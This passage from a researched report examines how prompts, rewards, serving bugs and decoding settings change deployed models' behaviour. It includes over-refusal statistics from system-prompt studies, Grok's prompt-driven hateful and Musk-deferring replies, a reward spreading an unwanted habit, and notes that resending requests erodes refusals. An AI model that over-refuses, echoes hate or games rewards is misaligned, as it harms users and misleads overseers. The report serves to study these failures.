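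The evidence is better than for the April update because OpenAI identified a specific reward and tracked the habit both with and without the prompt. But this is still the company's own analysis, and it doesn't establish how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the recycled examples. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but if a reward for one personality spread flattery in the same way, nobody could find it by searching for a word.

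OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its programming tool.

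## Changed instructions around an unchanged model: Grok in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

OpenAI used an added instruction to curb mentions of goblins in Codex, but new instructions can also cause bad behavior. In 2025, altered instructions twice led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to post inflammatory messages in public. In 2026, a limit on answer length was one of three product changes that made Anthropic's Claude Code worse. xAI and Anthropic traced these problems to the text and software around the model.

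### Unauthorized edits to Grok's prompt

Grok replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when a user tags it in a post. In February 2025, users who asked it to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had thought the change would help. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

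At about 3:15 AM on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt again without authorization. xAI said the new text directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to write about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match or the changing names of HBO's streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. CNBC got similar answers from Grok. There is no evidence that South Africa has organized killings of white farmers, as Czopek notes.

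When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologize and then bring up South Africa again, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The software sends the system prompt again with every message, so a user's correction can't remove the instruction. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behavior stopped within a few hours.

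A day after the edit, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this may have been a side effect, because the temporary prompt reportedly also told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. But that wording comes from Grok's own output and may be fabricated, and xAI did not clarify whether the edit and the Holocaust remarks were connected.

### Sixteen hours in July

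At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated software that handles posts before they reach the model. According to xAI's statement, reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, the update accidentally added outdated instructions to the text Grok received. The next day, Grok insinuated that people with Jewish surnames keep turning up in extremist activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with this supposed problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update.

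Some replies contained Nazi references that users hadn't asked for, as Engadget reports in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Turkey blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, according to Maginative (2025). xAI did not say what share of Grok's replies was affected.

The update had added eleven instructions, and xAI blamed three of them:

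- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should pick up on a post's tone, language and context and answer in the same vein.
- Grok should write engaging replies, as a person would, and leave out anything the post had already said.

These instructions could lead a bot to add more hate speech to a thread that already contains it. xAI said the lines made Grok reinforce a thread's leanings and prioritize engaging answers over its core values. The company did not blame the other eight lines, although they included one instruction to be "maximally based" and another not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

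xAI found the three lines through what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, a developer removes one part of a system and runs the same inputs again. Let $r(S)$ be the share of bad replies with the full set of lines $S$. The effect of removing line $i$ is then

$$\Delta_i = r(S) - r(S \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing one line at a time can mislead when lines work together. In a hypothetical case, 20 percent of replies are hateful when the line about tone and the line about offending people are both present, and none are when either is removed. Each line then appears to cause the entire problem. If either line is instead enough to produce the hateful replies by itself, removing just one changes nothing, and both look harmless. To rule this out, a developer has to test combinations, and eleven lines have 2,048 of them. xAI did not publish the rates it measured or the combinations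 it tried.

xAI says it tests a new model first by itself and then as part of the bot, with the bot's system prompt and a range of simulated X users. These tests are informative only if the model receives the same text as it does on X. xAI did not say whether it had run them on the July 7 update.

### Whether the cause was independent of the model

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in the sense that the company had changed the software and not the weights. It also said that no other service using a Grok model was affected, and the posts appeared only after the update.

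However, xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt a few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend. The new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as long as they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025). xAI's statement about the July 8 posts doesn't discuss this edit.

The New York Times tested how much such edits mattered by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API with the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it said data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses, which runs without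 these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

The public instructions therefore appear to have changed Grok's political answers before the faulty update. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The test can't show which line caused the changes, because several lines differed between the prompts.

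None of this proves that the public edit helped cause the praise of Hitler. A survey question sent through the API is very different from a hateful thread on X. xAI evidently didn't think that permitting Grok to be politically incorrect was dangerous by itself, since it brought back a prompt containing that permission on July 15. The public edit could still have made the accidental lines more harmful. xAI could have checked this by removing the public line while keeping the other eleven, but it reported no such test.

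Musk's explanation also conflicts with the company's. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted by Maginative. A foundation model is the general model underneath a product. If Musk was right, the instructions brought out something the model had learned from its training data.

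xAI soon had related trouble with Grok 4, the newer model it had released on July 9. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and sometimes picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The company changed the prompt to reduce both problems. For the second, it also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", The Decoder reports in *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

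A simple calculation shows why the same line can be harmless on one model and harmful on another. Let $p$ be the probability of a hateful reply to a certain post. Suppose $b$ describes the model's tendency without the added line and $s$ is the push that the line gives:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + s$$

If $b$ is −10 and $s$ is 4, the probability rises from 0.005 to 0.25 percent, and few users notice. If another model has a $b$ of −4, the same $s$ raises the probability from 1.8 to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice $s$ also varies between models because developers train them to respond to instructions differently. xAI would have needed to test the eleven lines on another model to show that the cause didn't depend on its own model.

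### Measured effects of system prompts on safety

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same user requests under different system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, with each priority written at three levels of detail.

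A prompt can raise the refusal rate in two ways. It can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can make the model refuse more of everything. To separate them, Gupta and Tanwisuth used a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve, and then

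$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of requests better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily.

System prompts mostly changed $c$, which averaged 0.55 under prompts that put answering first and 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first. It was lower under the refusing-first prompts in all 13 models. Across the eight priorities, $d'$ stayed between about 2.25 and 2.46. A model with a $d'$ of 2.4 would refuse 74 percent of unsafe requests and 4.0 percent of safe ones when $c$ is 0.55, and 82 percent and 6.7 percent when $c$ is 0.30. A developer who measured only the unsafe requests would see the improvement but not the additional refusals of safe ones.

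More detailed prompts had a similar effect. Models refused more readily when the prompt stated concrete conditions and a default for uncertain cases than when it only named a priority, but they didn't reliably get better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

The evidence for the newest commercial models is limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the ten open models 850 requests each, but gave GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 each. A small Llama model classified the answers, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels 69 percent of the time.

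Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, give an example of safety instructions that worked differently on two models. The team at Intel built a layer that adds safety instructions to a model's prompt, screens requests and blocks some answers. They revised the instructions through repeated tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, then also tried them on GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
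|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.3% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The tests had led to two added instructions meant to stop Haiku from refusing legitimate tasks. One told the model not to refuse on general legal grounds if a request fell outside the listed categories of harm. GPT-5.3-Codex received the same instruction, although it had not been refusing excessively. The layer did make GPT-5.3-Codex less likely to follow instructions hidden in a customer's message, obeying them 16 percent of the time instead of 24.

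The study used only 150 test items, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A later version of the layer significantly reduced unsafe behavior in two of six models and made no significant difference in the other four. Khan and colleagues conclude that developers should test such instructions on each model.

Larger effects appear when a developer changes more than the prompt. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four OpenAI models into five research agents without changing the models. Such an agent has its own instructions, and it may also provide tools and call the model repeatedly. The researchers made 50 harmful chemistry requests in plain words, with no attempt to trick the model, and tried each three times. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

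| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2 percent of the requests by itself and 72 percent inside DrugAgent. The same agent made no difference to GPT-6-Luna. Lee and colleagues didn't test the parts of the agents separately, so it is unknown how much of the 70-point increase came from the instructions. They also counted a request as harmful if any of three attempts succeeded, which gives a higher rate than a single attempt would.

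The judge's instructions also affect these scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had one judge model score answers under 12 different prompts. The judge labeled between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Across the tested models, most of the variation came from rewordings that did not change the prompt's structure or framing.

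### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that the tool had become worse. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that deleted earlier reasoning at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
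| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes lowered the quality of users' programming work, but Anthropic reported no loss of safety. They didn't affect the API, so an outsider testing the same models there would have found nothing wrong.

When Anthropic made the first change, it knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waiting times for most tasks. Users could raise the setting again, and the company added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. After hearing from more users, Anthropic set the default to high for most models and even higher for Opus 4.7.

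The second change was meant to make old sessions faster to resume. Anthropic stores text that a model has already processed so that the next message in a session costs less, but discards it after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, leaving less text to process again. A programming error made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn too. Claude kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The deletions also made the stored text unusable, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

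This fault got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions that Anthropic's staff ran. The company took more than a week to find the cause. When it later ran its own review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the error but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The third change was an instruction to write less. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent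 drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

A test has to be large to detect such a small drop. If a model solves a share $p$ of its tasks and each version attempts $n$ different tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a success rate of 70 percent and 500 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions' scores is 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the drop. The developer would need nearly 1,900 tasks per version to reduce the standard error to half the drop, or fewer if both versions were given the same tasks. Anthropic didn't say how many tasks its tests contained. The original set may have been too small or covered the wrong kind of work.

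The lowered effort and the deletion fault overlapped for less than two weeks, and Anthropic had fixed both before it added the length limits. But each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had started editing code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings fit Anthropic's account, although the company didn't confirm every claim in her report.

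### New controls on prompt changes

After the unauthorized edit of May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter checks to keep employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. These measures address unauthorized edits to the prompt. In July, however, a software update accidentally added old instructions, so people reviewing prompt edits could easily have missed them.

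The published history of Grok's prompts was also incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that it lacked the line about offending people. xAI was updating the history by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

After the July episode, xAI deleted the outdated instructions and rewrote the system. It also simulated the threads that had led to the bad replies to check that the problem was gone. The company said it had added monitoring and new checks before release but gave no details. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as empirical evidence supported them.

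Anthropic's controls focus on measuring the effect of each edit. The company promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly on each model, and to keep removing lines to see what each contributes. An instruction written for one model should reach only that model. Anthropic will add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make Claude less capable. More of its employees will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

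Tests like these would have been more likely than xAI's May measures to catch the July fault, if they used the complete text the model receives and included hostile threads. But Anthropic designed its measures to protect quality, and a test of programming ability wouldn't reveal that a bot echoes hate speech.

xAI's approach has an advantage for outsiders. Access to Grok's earlier prompts let the New York Times reconstruct how the bot had answered at different times. Anthropic promised to explain its product decisions more fully, but its post doesn't commit the company to announcing every prompt change. One commenter quoted by InfoQ called it deceptive to change the prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. Another user said that instructions to be brief had remained in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic withdrew the length limits. A complete public record of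 the prompts would make such claims easy to check.

Even a complete record of prompts would leave out other ways of changing a model's answers. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects that the company was also using other methods, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about those methods.

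## The faults in serving Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, months before the changes to Claude Code, users began reporting that Claude had become worse, but Anthropic couldn't tell these first reports from the normal variation in feedback. By late August, developers were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some speculated that the company was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder.

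Anthropic investigated and on September 17 attributed the decline in quality to three separate faults in its serving stack. It denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that denial, but users were right to complain that quality had declined. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the episode notable because such complaints often prove unfounded.

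| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 to 18 | Sonnet 4 |
| Improbable tokens made likely | August 25 | August 28 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of one million tokens, and had configured separate servers for it. On August 5, its routing software began sending some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, which returned worse answers. Anthropic didn't explain why the servers handled short requests badly.

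At first the error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. It was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

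About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A low error rate can reach that many people because a programming session involves many requests. If each request independently has a probability $q$ of going to the wrong server, the chance that a user with $n$ requests encounters the error at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

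With $q$ at 0.8 percent, this chance reaches 30 percent after 45 requests. But the requests weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and tended to send follow-up requests to the same server. Some users therefore got a series of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and said in a September 9 status notice that the problem was resolved. But the rollout was not complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI until September 16, or on Bedrock until September 18.

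### Improbable tokens in the answers

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that run on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. An optimization meant to speed up the model then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and Claude's code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors, which can stop a program from running.

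Willison quotes an earlier status notice that says Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours, from August 25 to 28. The notice lists "lower intelligence", malformed responses and trouble using tools in Claude Code, and attributes them to an update of the serving stack. The dates match those of the faulty configuration. Anthropic reversed the update for Opus 4.1 on August 28, but Sonnet 4 continued to produce improbable tokens until September 2. Bedrock and Vertex AI customers didn't have this problem.

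### A compiler fault behind a workaround

The remaining fault occurred in decoding. Anthropic uses top-p, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, to keep nonsensical tokens out of Claude's answers. To apply it, the software first has to find the most probable tokens. This is complicated on TPUs because Anthropic divides each model among tens of chips or more, and the probabilities are spread across them.

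In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. Engineers added a workaround for this case. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to a difference in numerical precision.

Claude's models compute token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that does many of these calculations is built for 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, may convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable.

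Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4005, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4004. One operation finds the highest probability at 32 bits and gets 0.4005. Another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least 0.4005, so it discards the top token.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code to remove this mismatch. The engineers thought they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in an operation called approximate top-k.

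Top-k selects the $k$ most probable tokens. An approximate version is faster but may get some of the least probable tokens on the list wrong, which shouldn't affect the quality of the answers. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and left out the most probable token.

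The following invented probabilities show what this can do. A model is completing the sentence "At sea level, water boils at 100 degrees", and top-p is set so that all five tokens remain available:

| Next token | Normal probability | With the top token lost |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| C | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| centigrade | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Fahrenheit | 1.5% | 15.0% |
| Kelvin | 0.5% | 5.0% |

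The chance of a wrong unit rises from 2 to 20 percent. If the lost token had probability $p_1$, each remaining token's probability $p_i$ becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1-p_1}$$

Losing the top token therefore distorts the probabilities most when the model was nearly certain. The other tokens become 1.4 times as likely if $p_1$ was 30 percent, but 100 times as likely if it was 99 percent. Programming languages often allow only one sensible next token, such as a closing bracket, so the fault can be especially damaging in code. At temperature 0, the model would write "C" every time the fault occurred, which is a correct answer in this example.

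Anthropic struggled to reproduce the fault. It appeared only sometimes, depending on which other operations ran before or after top-k and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the same code gave correct results on CPUs.

The company confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and restored the old sampling code there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that fit the fault. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but also restored the old code there as a precaution.

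### Why detection took weeks

Before Anthropic changes its infrastructure, it normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model themselves, and the company first deploys the change to a small group. These checks did not reveal the decline that users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a stray character and then corrects it, it can still get full marks on a test that checks only the final result.

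Anthropic also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. As an invented example, suppose Sonnet 4 solves 70 percent of its tasks on the right servers and 50 percent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. A developer comparing success rates before and after the routing error would need more than 650,000 tasks for each measurement to reduce the standard error of the difference to half that drop. If the developer compared the two types of server directly, 46 tasks on each would reduce the standard error to half the 20-point gap.

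A benchmark can detect a routing error only if its requests pass through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic already evaluated its systems regularly, but it now plans to run evaluations continuously on the production systems to catch this kind of error.

Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause from the complaints because the symptoms and their frequency varied by platform. Together, the complaints looked like a random decline in quality. Even when they spiked on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change it had made that day.

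Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations with Claude, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

Anthropic credited detailed reports from users with helping it find the faults. Its public notices made the faults seem less serious than its final report did. Anthropic wrote in the September 9 entry of its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It did not disclose that the share had peaked at 16 percent, or what share of Claude Code users were affected, until its report of September 17. Anthropic has not said what share of requests the other two faults affected.

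Anthropic's report describes a loss of quality but gives no measurements of safety behavior. It mentions safety evaluations only as part of the company's usual checks. The compiler fault could in principle have weakened refusals, since a model often assigns a very high probability to the token that begins one. If the fault dropped that token, though, the next most likely token might well have begun another refusal. Without measurements from those weeks, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude complied with more harmful requests.

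### Repairs and new tests

Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty configuration and began testing for unexpected characters whenever it deploys new software. It also replaced approximate top-k with the exact version, which no longer slowed the model as much as before, and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision. The exact version may include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so Anthropic said a few users might benefit from adjusting top-p. The company is working with the compiler's developers on the underlying fault.

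To find future problems sooner, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably tell working versions of its software from broken ones. It also promised tools for investigating user complaints while protecting users' privacy. But the following spring, the company's tests failed to catch a fault that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from Claude Code sessions.

Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticized the apparent absence of unit tests, which compare the output of one piece of code with a known correct result. He noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault only printed its output. Automatically comparing approximate and exact top-k would need much less computation than a benchmark of whole answers and give less noisy results. The comparison would still have to run on TPUs with the right batch size and model configuration, and it could miss a fault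 that disappears when other operations change.

Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind questioned whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the slower development and the harm to customers. Anthropic says using all three gives it the capacity and geographic reach to serve users worldwide.

### Similar faults at other developers

OpenAI also had a routing failure when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. ChatGPT used an automatic router to assign each prompt to one of several versions of GPT-5, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks (VentureBeat, *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that this "autoswitcher" had been out of order for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. In the same post, reproduced by Willison (2025), he announced changes to how the router chooses a model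 and promised to show users more clearly which model was answering.

Anthropic's error sent requests to the wrong servers for the same model, whereas a failure of OpenAI's router could give a user a different model. Altman didn't say how many prompts the failure affected. It happened during a disappointing launch, which Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes, so users who found GPT-5 weak on its first day couldn't easily tell whether the model or the router was the cause.

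ChatGPT had an earlier and more obvious failure on February 20, 2024, when it produced nonsensical text. OpenAI (2024) traced this to an optimization that introduced a bug in how the model picked tokens. The low-level programs that do the model's calculations returned incorrect results on certain GPU configurations.

OpenAI later investigated complaints about its programming tool Codex after they increased around the launch of the gpt-5-codex model on September 15, 2025. Neither the team's own use of the tool nor its main product statistics had immediately shown a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller problems but no single large cause.

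One fault was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can pick so that its output fits a required format. The bug could make the model switch languages mid-answer, for example from English to Korean, and affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and took those machines out of service.

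An intended feature of Codex also caused a problem. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. Performance fell as the number of summaries in a session increased, and users were relying on summaries more often. OpenAI changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries and began warning users about long conversations.

The investigation also found that OpenAI's software had begun to add two extra newline characters around the description of the tools available to the model. The team concluded that neither this nor two months of changes to the prompt had affected performance. To make faults easier to trace, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers use. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) describes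 a fault in the Codex program on users' own computers that the investigation had missed and that OpenAI fixed in January 2026.

Heavy traffic can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. Users of GLM-5 models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's account, engineers could reproduce the errors only after they simulated production conditions and increased the load. One cause was a timing conflict in the memory that holds the model's record of text it has already processed. The software could assign that memory to a new request before it had finished writing data for an old one.

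Developers also sometimes send users to a weaker model on purpose. In 2026, OpenAI began redirecting requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 when automated monitors detected signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide *Cyber Safety* that the monitors may occasionally flag legitimate work. When it published the guide, only the latest test version of its command-line program notified users of the switch, and it expected to add notices to its other programs within days.

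## Decoding settings, number precision and hosting provider

Anyone who runs a language model has to decide how the software picks tokens, how precisely it stores the weights and how many requests it processes together. Customers of an open model can also choose among hosting companies, each with its own software. Developers often test refusals under only one combination of these settings. Under another, a model can answer a particular harmful request differently, even if its average quality and average refusal rate stay the same.

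### Temperature, top-k and top-p

A lower temperature favors the likeliest tokens, while top-k and top-p remove the least likely ones from the choice. As an invented example, suppose a model has processed a harmful request and five tokens could begin its answer. "I" and "Sorry" lead to a refusal, and the other three lead to a compliant answer:

| First token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k of 2 | Top-p of 0.95 |
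|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 70.0% | 91.7% | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Sorry | 20.0% | 7.5% | 22.2% | 20.8% |
| Sure | 6.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Here | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| To | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model begins to comply 10 percent of the time at temperature 1, but only about 0.9 percent at temperature 0.5. If compliant tokens were more likely than refusal tokens, lowering the temperature would instead make refusals rarer. Changing the temperature can therefore increase harmful answers to some requests and reduce them for others, with little effect on the average.

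Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this on four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. This table gives the share of requests for which the label differed between seeds at the same temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
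|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Verdicts became less stable as the temperature rose, but the models did not comply more often on average. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0, where it made up 3.0 percent of answers. Larsen warns that this may not mean the models were safer, because answers at high temperatures can be too incoherent to help anyone.

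The percentages in the table are much higher than the chance that one user sees a changed verdict. They count a move from refusal to partial compliance as a change, and they grow with the number of attempts. If a request has a 5 percent chance of getting an unusual verdict, the chance of at least one such verdict is about 23 percent in five attempts and 64 percent in 20. Over all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, between 18 and 28 percent of requests got more than one label. Resending a harmful request raises the chance of compliance in the same way, so an average refusal rate of 99 percent offers little protection against a patient user.

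Most of the instability came from requests whose harm is debatable. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. About 89 percent of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. For the Llama model, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0. A developer who tests each request once can therefore estimate the average fairly well but will misjudge some individual requests.

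Temperature changes average safety in some models. Fraser and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in their experiments on harmless fine-tuning data. Every Llama-based model was more harmful on average at 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. Testing the Llama-based models only at 0 would have underestimated their average harmfulness for customers who used 0.7.

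### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. In a common method, the software divides the weights into small groups and replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With $b$ bits per weight, there are $2^b$ values, so in a group that runs from $w_{\min}$ to $w_{\max}$ the spacing is

$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

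If a group of weights runs from −0.075 to 0.075, 4 bits allow 16 values that lie 0.01 apart, so a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.025. Eight bits allow 256 values, and no weight moves by more than 0.0003. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter the size of the usual 16-bit original, which lets people run a model on a laptop or phone.

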